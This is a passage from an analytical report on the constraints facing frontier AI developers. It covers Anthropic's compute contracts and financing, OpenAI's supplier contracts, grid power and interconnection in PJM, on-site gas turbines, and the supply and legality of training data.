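Minimum payments also make it expensive to move work to another supplier. Suppose Google's minimum applied year by year, and Anthropic moved $4 billion of work to Amazon, taking its spending with Google $4 billion below the minimum. Anthropic would still owe Google that $4 billion and would also have to pay Amazon for the work. A developer with several suppliers normally bargains by threatening to move its business, but this threat isn't very convincing if the developer has already promised to pay its current supplier.

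Renting from several cloud providers would not help Anthropic much if TSMC stopped production, because they would all run short of new machines at the same time. Anthropic could keep using the machines already installed only as long as their owners honoured the contracts.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors through its Anthropic Direct programme, in which it leases accelerators and puts them in data centres dedicated to its own use. It reserves the data centres early and chooses the accelerators later, when its needs "are more certain". It hopes this long-term capacity will replace more expensive short-term capacity. Rent under the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion, excluding interest, according to Forlini.

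Other companies still find the land, arrange the power, provide the buildings and run them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites that developers are building for Anthropic, with room for computers that draw 1.43 gigawatts. At Lake Mariner, for example, TeraWulf is responsible for completing the buildings. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them for an initial ten years and provides the capacity to Anthropic.

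Project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the five sites. The lenders supply the money before the buildings exist and expect to be repaid from the rent. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. At Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment towards the debt. In return, it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

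Anthropic Direct therefore gives Anthropic more control over which machines it uses and when, but Google, its largest competitor in the cloud business, still designs the TPUs and guarantees some of the rent. Anthropic also loses the convenience of having one company handle everything. If TeraWulf finishes late, for example, Anthropic may have accelerators with nowhere to put them.

### How investors paid for $34.5 billion of TPUs

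The accelerators cost more than the buildings. Anthropic has what Epoch AI calls vendor-supported financing for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs. In this kind of financing, a supplier uses its own creditworthiness to help a customer's project borrow. The supplier doesn't lend the money, but it promises to cover part of the loss if the customer stops paying.

A special-purpose company, AI XPV Platform, exists only to own the TPUs and collect rent for them. Anthropic agreed to lease the TPUs from it for five years. Based on that lease, investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed to lend AI XPV Platform $34.5 billion to buy TPU racks. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The racks are collateral, so the lenders can sell them to recover money if the rent stops.

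The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps them from lending large sums against machines that don't exist yet. The payments should total around $24 billion by summer 2027.

There are three classes of debt, usually called tranches, which carry different amounts of risk.

| Class | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Repaid before class B, with Broadcom's backstop |
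| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before class B, with Broadcom's backstop |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, with no backstop |

Broadcom, which makes the TPUs for Google, provides the backstop because the deal sells more of them. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, it would have to cover what the class A lenders were still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If all the debt were outstanding,

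Broadcom's payment = min($29 billion, max(0, $30 billion − sale proceeds))

If the racks sold for $20 billion, the class A lenders would get all of it, Broadcom would pay them another $10 billion, and the class B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the class B lenders would get $2 billion back. These amounts would shrink over time as Anthropic's rent pays down the debt.

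Class B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on the backstop's value to lenders, because A2's lenders are also repaid first, which makes A2 safer.

Broadcom has lent to Anthropic more directly too. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash rent under an equipment lease. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years:

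$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

This gives Anthropic more time to pay if revenue comes in slowly, but it costs more than the class A debt. If the notes and the backstop are separate arrangements, as they appear to be, Broadcom could have about $71 billion at risk on one customer.

### Could the money run out?

Epoch AI argues from these deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly that much, a lot of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Investors bought $4.5 billion of class B debt without a backstop, which suggests some were willing to rely on Anthropic and the value of the racks for repayment. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone now hope to finance more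 than 20 gigawatts in a similar way by the end of 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

But 87 per cent of the TPU debt had a backstop, so the deal is better evidence of lenders' confidence in Broadcom than in Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue also grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and lenders might treat a developer with ordinary growth very differently.

A common objection is that the money suppliers invest in developers comes back to them. Google buys shares in Anthropic, Anthropic uses the money to rent Google's computers, and Google reports the rent as revenue. An interviewer in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called such deals a recurring worry. If suppliers provided most of the money developers spent, demand for computing power could disappear as soon as suppliers stopped funding it.

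Anthropic's revenue was well above its computing bill in the third quarter, so it isn't in that situation at present. Broadcom, Google and Amazon have promised financing that, together with November's private share sale, comes to at most $103 billion, about a ninth of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Most of the money will therefore have to come from customers and outside investors.

The objection is more convincing when applied to who bears the losses. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its rent just as Broadcom was losing other orders, and used TPUs would sell for less. So Broadcom would have to pay the most when it could least afford to. Google would face the same problem with its guarantees and its Anthropic shares. A backstop works much better when one developer fails for reasons of its own than when the whole industry is in trouble.

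Smaller companies are likely to run short of money first. In November, Anthropic added a warning that some suppliers depend on outside financing and that capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" without it. The cloud company Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing for its part of the work. Musk wrote on 25 October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with those companies. If he is right, though, the tighter market would weaken Epoch AI's August conclusion. A shortage of financing probably won't limit Anthropic itself in the next year or two, but it could well delay some of the buildings Anthropic is counting on.

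### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI had published no prospectus by mid-November 2026, so its terms are less clear. A running count in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts for computing power at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. The Anthropic figure is well below the $900.9 billion in the filing, probably because the count leaves out some leases and other commitments. The count also includes contracts at their stated maximum value, so it is best used for comparing suppliers.

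| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | none listed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | at least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon | about $138 billion | at least $110.0 billion |

The Amazon figure for OpenAI is AIStockWire's $248 billion total for both developers minus Anthropic's $110 billion. On these numbers, OpenAI's three largest suppliers hold about 94 per cent of its contracts by value, and the others hold about $42 billion. Oracle's share is its part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

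Much of OpenAI's spending so far has gone to Microsoft. In accounts described by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, payments to Microsoft made up about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total costs of $34 billion. The new contracts with Oracle and Amazon should reduce that share considerably.

AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Most of OpenAI's contract value has no published cancellation terms, so its contracts may be equally strict.

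### How much the suppliers depend on developers

The suppliers have also come to rely on a few developers, though to very different degrees. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the average yearly value of each supplier's contract with Anthropic to that supplier's total revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's contract as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
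| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale's figure is so high because it has promised to build far more than it now operates. A headline linked from 龙's article put its contracts at $103 billion in September, with Microsoft and Anthropic responsible for 85 per cent. If either left, Nscale would have trouble borrowing against its remaining contracts.

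The three hyperscalers look safer by comparison, but their future orders depend more on a few customers than their current revenue does. At the end of September, customers had committed to spend about $578 billion with Amazon's cloud business in future. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19 per cent of that. OpenAI's contracts would bring the two developers' share to up to 43 per cent, if Amazon counts the contracts at full value and the developers have paid little of it so far.

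Amazon also has a great deal to lose as an investor. It valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic owes it for computing.

If a supplier lost a developer's business during a shortage of computing power, it could rent its data centres to someone else, as SpaceX told the regulator it would. But if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped paying because demand for AI had collapsed, suppliers would find few other customers for so many machines, and the companies that had borrowed to build them would still have to repay their lenders.

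## Electricity and powered sites

The computers that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to rent all need somewhere to plug in. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Running at that level all year, one of them would use

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh

American power plants generated about 4,430 TWh in 2025, so one such site would use about 0.2 per cent of the total. The country could supply many such sites if the only requirement were enough energy over a year.

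Electricity has to reach a data centre at the moment it is used, through lines and transformers that can carry it. A data centre drawing a gigawatt takes as much power through one connection as about 800,000 American homes use on average through many small ones. The region's power plants also have to meet this extra demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, when they have little spare capacity. Developers therefore compete for powered sites, meaning land with permission to build and a working connection of the right size.

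Power supply is tight in the region served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. The region includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. For every megawatt of forecast peak demand, PJM requires about 0.94 megawatts of capacity that it counts as reliable, so a one-gigawatt site adds about 940 megawatts to the requirement. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), its July auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, just over half of what one such site would need.

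A data centre is much easier for the grid to accommodate if it can use less power when the grid is most strained. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take another 76 gigawatts of demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by an average of 0.25 per cent. That is equivalent to switching a site off completely for 22 hours a year. The estimate covers power plants but not local lines, which might still be too small.

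### From application to energisation

A data centre developer starts by applying to the local utility, with evidence that it controls the land and a schedule of how much power it wants and when. PJM, a US grid operator, has no queue of its own for large users (PJM, 2026). Utilities tell PJM what they expect to connect, and PJM judges how much of that demand is likely to materialise. In September, 12 utilities presented requests to PJM, mostly for data centres.

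Engineers then study what the new load would do to the grid. They simulate the hours of highest demand, remove one line or transformer at a time, and check whether anything else overloads. They also check what happens if the data centre suddenly disconnects, because losing a gigawatt of demand can disturb the grid as much as losing a power station.

The study usually produces a list of network upgrades, such as a new substation or a heavier line. Building a new line is often the slowest step because it may need land from many owners and approval from a state regulator. The utility and the developer also have to agree on who pays.

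The site also needs transformers, which reduce the voltage of the transmission line to a level the site can use, and switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers that isolates faults. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, with a lot of manual work and a special steel that few mills make. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. A developer that orders one only after a year-long connection study would therefore wait about three and a half years. Ordering it when the study starts would save a year, but the developer might end up with a transformer for a site that the utility won't connect.

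The last step is energisation. The utility tests the protective equipment, switches on the connection and lets the data centre increase its demand in stages.

The whole process takes much longer in some places than in others. In PJM, the study alone is projected to take two years. In 2024 Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, told developers that the largest data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection. Akimitsu's figure of about five years is for new power plants, which go through a separate queue from electricity users such as data centres. The two waits add up only when a data centre can't connect until somebody has built a plant to supply it.

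### Federal rules

American states regulate retail electricity sales, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. This division is less clear for a data centre that connects directly to a transmission line. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider national rules for big users of electricity, which the industry calls large loads.

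On 18 June 2026 FERC chose a slower route, ordering six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules within 60 days or propose new ones. It wanted faster studies, clearer rules on who pays for transmission, and arrangements for data centres with their own generators. It also asked for a new service for users that can reduce their demand, and a way to study power plants together with large users nearby. The order was less than the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

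Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not by themselves change any operator's rules. They apply only to the regional operators, and White & Case notes that FERC left its national proceeding open for possible action elsewhere. The orders do not cover the separate grids that serve Memphis, where SpaceX has its largest data centres, and most of Texas.

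PJM had already proposed to cut power in emergencies to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026).

On 16 November the grid operators filed new proposals. Those from operators other than PJM focused on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). PJM's plan, Fast Energization, would study power plants and large users together and cut the projected time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Applicants would have to show earlier that they had money and a real project.

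Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined queue would slow down both power plants and their customers. Miller works for an association of companies that buy electricity, which would be affected by the change. The objection is plausible, because engineers may have to redo a combined study when one large project drops out. PJM hopes that higher upfront payments will keep out the projects most likely to drop out. The combined queue was still only a proposal in early December, so a company choosing a site couldn't count on the shorter wait.

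### What scarce capacity costs in PJM

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available in a later year. This promise is called capacity, and PJM sets its price in an auction separate from the sale of electricity.

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Total value | Reserve above peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
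| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

The last three prices are the highest FERC allowed. In April 2026, it extended the price limits to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

The July auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. PJM aims for a reserve of 20 per cent, which should limit shortages to one every ten years. A smaller reserve makes shortages more likely, but it doesn't make blackouts certain.

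PJM also simulated the auction without the cap. The price was $554.72 in most of the region and the total was $29.7 billion. Buyers would have paid 70 per cent more, but the auction would have secured only 77 more megawatts. Nearly every plant that offered capacity had already sold it at the capped price, and the auction took place only 23 months before the delivery year, which is too late for most companies to start building a plant. PJM doesn't know how owners would have bid without a cap, and higher prices might attract more investment over several years.

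Data centre operators can easily afford these prices. At $325, the 940 megawatts of capacity for a gigawatt site cost about $112 million a year. The TPU deal described earlier provides $34.5 billion for roughly a gigawatt of machines, or $6.9 billion a year over five years. Capacity would therefore add less than 2 per cent to the cost of the hardware.

Households notice the increase much more. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). That share comes to about $450 per resident of the region over four years, although businesses pay part of it and some buyers had fixed their prices beforehand.

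Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put more of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt its model of how much capacity the region needs and estimated that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be partly right, since a badly designed auction makes growing demand more expensive than it has to be.

#### How much of the demand is real?

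PJM planned an emergency purchase to fill the gap. The contracts would run for up to 15 years, and large users would pay for them. FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months. Bidding should now open on 1 March 2027, according to PJM (2026).

By then PJM may need to buy as little as 630 megawatts to cover its shortfall, down from 6,800, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, according to analysts cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). In November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. They warned that consumers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

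This resembles the inflated chip forecasts that TSMC has to discount. A developer that wants one data centre may apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets power first, so each utility counts the same project. But a lower forecast doesn't prove that the demand was imaginary, because some projects may have dropped out when they couldn't get equipment or a connection in time.

The remaining gap will take years to close. In October PJM approved a fast-track connection for 2.1 gigawatts of new capacity, which it expects to be running by mid-2029, according to Howland's *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power* (2026). Nearly 1.7 gigawatts of that is storage, which helps at peak times but must be charged by other plants.

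### Colossus and its turbines

A developer that doesn't want to wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, did this at its first large data centre, Colossus, in Memphis. It used gas turbines on trailers to get the site running in 2024, before the local utility could supply enough power. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 turbines, with a capacity of about 420 megawatts. The site later got a 150-megawatt grid connection and a large set of Tesla batteries.

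Batteries are useful there even when the turbines have enough capacity. Thousands of accelerators can pause together during a training run and start again a moment later, and a turbine can't follow such swings in demand smoothly. But batteries can't replace the turbines for long. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computers at Colossus 2, the larger site nearby, could draw 946 megawatts, excluding cooling. Running them for four hours would take about 3.8 gigawatt-hours of storage.

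Many of the turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former power station. The company ran turbines in both states before it had air permits for them, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need permits. In July 2025 the Memphis health department approved 15 turbines for the first site, and in March 2026 Mississippi's regulators approved 41 in Southaven. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave formal notice that it intended to sue over the turbines at each site because they release pollution near people's homes.

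Colossus shows that a determined company can get hundreds of megawatts in months instead of years. But the company still depends on others for fuel, machines and permission.

Small gas turbines generating a gigawatt burn roughly 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That is only about 0.2 per cent of American production, but getting it to one site is difficult and requires a pipeline with spare capacity. Gas is also hard to store in large amounts above ground, so if the pipeline failed, the turbines would stop almost at once unless they could switch to another fuel.

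Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or about four years of production at its target of roughly 20 gigawatts a year. SpaceX avoided the wait by using smaller turbines, many of them rented. Smaller turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity, and they are also getting harder to find because other developers now want them too.

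An isolated site also needs its own spare capacity. Generating a gigawatt takes 63 turbines of 16 megawatts each, plus several more to cover repairs and breakdowns. A customer on the grid shares backup capacity with other customers. This is one reason developers that start with turbines usually still want a grid connection, and may keep the turbines as a reserve once connected.

The extra expense of on-site power is easy to justify if the alternative is waiting. If on-site power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, supplying a gigawatt costs an extra $438 million a year. If $34.5 billion of accelerators lose their value over five years, leaving them idle for six months wastes about $3.5 billion, enough to cover the extra cost of power for nearly eight years.

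Nuclear power won't help much before the end of the decade. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner hopes to restart in 2027. The same year, Google ordered power from new small reactors, the first of which is due by 2030. Most such contracts deliver power through the public grid, so the data centre still needs a grid connection.

Data centres in orbit could draw solar power nearly all the time and would have no nearby residents to object to them. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and Google plans to test two prototypes in early 2027. Neither company has shown that it can cool and maintain computers in space at a competitive price, and both would need at least as many chips in orbit as on the ground.

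### Are chips or power the tighter limit?

The amount of computing power a developer can switch on depends on whichever it has less of:

working accelerators = min(accelerators delivered, site power ÷ power per accelerator)

If a cabinet of 72 GPUs and its share of the cooling use 150 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site can run about 480,000 GPUs. Any GPUs delivered beyond that number would sit unused until the site had more power.

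Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company was short of powered buildings close to where it needed them, and might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. Anthropic reserves data centres before it chooses accelerators, which also suggests that sites take longer to obtain than chips.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that chips were a tighter constraint than power. TSMC couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, even after allowing for customers whose data centres weren't ready. If a lack of power had been holding back the whole industry, accelerators would have piled up and customers would have postponed orders.

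Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was unlikely to hold back American AI companies much, because they could afford expensive alternatives to the grid. The example of the idle accelerators supports this. A company can rent turbines within a few months if it pays enough, but it can't build a chip factory that quickly, however much it spends.

Chips were probably the tighter limit on the world's total computing power in 2026. Electricity had more effect on where companies could put the machines and how soon they could switch them on, so Nadella and TSMC can both be right. Electricity could become the tighter limit around 2028 if the new chip and memory factories open on time, because PJM expects to be short of capacity then and the large turbine makers will still be working through their orders.

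### The consent of the neighbours

Money helps developers less when people who live near a site oppose the project. A data centre usually needs city or county approval for its buildings, and often for its water supply. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data-centre project, and St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data-centre applications for a year. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

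Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use, turbine exhaust and the loss of farmland, and in the PJM grid region they can now also cite their electricity bills. A data centre employs few people compared with a factory once it is running, but its developer can offer tax revenue, pay for the grid upgrades it needs or agree to use less power in emergencies.

A refusal by one council usually only delays a developer, which can look for land in the next county, so any single council is much easier to replace than TSMC. A statewide moratorium would do more damage, especially if neighbouring states copied it, and a company that had already ordered its transformers and accelerators would have little time to start again. On-site generation can make the problem worse. Colossus's turbines reduced the power it needed from the utility but led to two air-permit disputes.

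### China and the Gulf

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity much faster. Its state-owned grid companies build long transmission lines ahead of demand, and the government encourages data centres to move to western provinces with plenty of wind, sun and coal. Chinese developers are therefore much less likely than American ones to have accelerators but no electricity to run them. Some local governments subsidise power for data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work. Cheap power can make up for this inefficiency, but only if developers can get enough chips.

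The Gulf states have cheap gas, strong sunshine and governments that can assign land, fuel and a grid connection to a project without much local resistance. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, including a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI and its partners. A developer that builds there avoids the wait for a grid connection in the United States, but it needs a US export licence for its accelerators and depends on the host government for nearly everything else.

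## Training data

Data differs from chips and electricity in that training doesn't use it up and a supplier can't easily take it back. If every website blocked OpenAI's crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages), OpenAI would still have everything it had already copied. Developers therefore depend on others mainly for new data and for the legal right to keep using the data they have.

Six kinds of data go into a frontier model, and different people control the supply of each.

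| Kind of data | Who controls the supply |
|---|---|
| Public web text | Site owners, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Licensed archives | Publishers, and websites such as Reddit |
| Work by paid experts | The experts and the firms that recruit them |
| Practice environments, where a model learns by trial and error | Specialist firms, or the developer itself |
| Users' conversations | The developer, if its users agree |
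| Model-generated data | Whoever runs the model |

A newcomer would find it hard to match an established developer's collection of user conversations, because nobody sells them in bulk. OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumers' chats unless the user opts out, but by default they don't train on business customers' chats.

### How much text is left?

The best-known forecast of when developers will run out of text is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). The researchers estimated that the world had between 4.6 trillion and 17 trillion words of high-quality text, meaning books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and well-chosen web pages. The largest training sets then held about 2 trillion words, and the researchers expected developers to use up this high-quality text by about 2026.

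The researchers were roughly right about the growth. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about 11 trillion English words, more than the central estimate of 9 trillion words of good text. But developers didn't run out of text, because ordinary web pages worked well after careful filtering, and models could usefully train on the same text several times.

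In a 2024 revision, the group put the usable stock of public text at about 400 trillion tokens. They predicted that a single training run would use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The calculation uses two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6 calculations per weight per token, and a given amount of computing goes furthest with about 20 tokens per weight. A run of C calculations then needs

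tokens = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

By this estimate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ calculations would use about 400 trillion tokens, the whole stock. A recent frontier run of 10²⁶ calculations would use about 18 trillion, less than 5 per cent of it.

Developers often use more text than this, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. With the same computing power, training on k times the recommended number of tokens per weight requires √k times as much text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts k at up to 100 for frontier models. At k = 100, the same run would need about 180 trillion tokens, nearly half the stock.

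The text required for pre-training also doubles each year, because computing grows about fourfold, while web text grows by only 3 per cent a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). At the highest value of k, developers would reach the limit a little over a year after such a run, so 2028 still looks plausible, though they may reach it sooner. This is only a rough check, because frontier developers keep the size of their datasets secret.

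If text were already holding developers back, their models should be getting better at predicting it more slowly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is the average loss,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. In other words, the typical probability given to the right token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. Anthropic's loss has fallen over time too, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

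So a shortage of text hasn't stopped pre-training from improving, at least for code. The figures don't separate the effects of more computing, better methods and new data, and code is easier to generate artificially than most prose. OpenAI may be short of text but have found ways around it.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way round a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Earlier research summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that repeating data about four times caused almost no loss of quality, but that further repetition stopped helping at around 40 times. After too many repetitions, a model memorises its examples and gets worse at predicting new text.

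Kim and colleagues looked for a better training method using only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero and discourages memorising. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these changes matched the standard method with about a fifth of the data. Running a group of eight models would take a lot of computing, but a single model trained to imitate the group kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

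Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also made the model predict each passage with random words hidden, so that it couldn't rely on memorised details. This had about the same effect as using 1.3 times as much data.

If the need for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving postpones the limit by a little over two years. But Kim and colleagues' main experiments used about 90,000 times less text than the 18 trillion tokens above. They predict that the saving will hold for larger datasets, though nobody has publicly shown this near frontier scale.

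The choice of text matters as well as the amount. Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of the published training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Some of the improvement from data came from copying more of the web, but a lot came from filtering it better, which a developer can do without anyone's help. Patel and Han warn that large models probably gain less from careful filtering, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too.

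Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding text from social networks and messaging apps to the web could bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but would delay reaching the limit by only about a year and a half. Much of this text is also low-quality or private, and rival companies own it.

### Websites that block crawlers

Most site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may copy. The file has no legal force of its own, but the major search engines obey it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined these files and the terms of service for 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. It used archived copies to track monthly changes in the rules since 2016.

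Restrictions rose sharply after mid-2023, when OpenAI and Google gave site owners a way to block AI crawlers by name. By April 2024, sites holding 5 to 7 per cent of all the text had completely blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler, up from about 1 per cent. Among the largest and most important sites, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent. For news sites in that group, it was nearly 45 per cent.

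These totals overstate what any one developer lost, because they include sites that block only one crawler. In one of the three datasets, the most important sites blocked OpenAI from 25.9 per cent of their text, Anthropic from 13.3 per cent, Google's AI crawler from 9.8 per cent and Meta from 4.1 per cent. They blocked Google's search crawler from only 1 per cent, since few owners want to disappear from search results. Google can therefore still crawl pages that its rivals can't, although this doesn't give it permission to train on them.

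Many website owners seem to have acted too late to protect their older pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset built from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. About 353,000 of the robots.txt files it checked mentioned Common Crawl's crawler. That crawler respects such files, so the owners probably added the rule after the archive had copied their pages.

Blocking has become easier to enforce since then. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, said in July 2025 that more than a million customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. It made blocking the default for new customers and began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets a website's owner set a price per page and returns an error message to crawlers whose operators don't agree to pay. Developers can still disguise their crawlers or buy pages from someone who does, but at greater legal risk.

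### What the courts have decided

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this rule to AI training, and both ruled for the developer on that question, but for different reasons.

Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally train on copyrighted books and scan printed books it had bought. That gives developers a source that publishers can't easily cut off, because anyone can buy a second-hand book. But he found that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. In a separate case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors hadn't shown that its models hurt their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, so authors with better evidence might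 win.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. It will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors and publishers had claimed 91 per cent of them, AP (2026) reported. The payment equals about two weeks of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The settlement covers past conduct and doesn't license future training. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling. The case was one of dozens of its kind, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

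The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on headnotes, Westlaw's short summaries of legal points. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). ROSS had copied Westlaw's material to build a direct competitor, whereas a general chatbot learns from millions of sources and does many other things. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, and its rulings don't bind courts in California or New York, where most of the large AI cases are.

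Madigan, who writes for a group that represents copyright owners, nevertheless thinks the reasoning is a bad sign for chatbot makers (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes at all, because there are only a few ways to state a point of law briefly. The ruling seems most dangerous for developers that train on one company's work to replace it.

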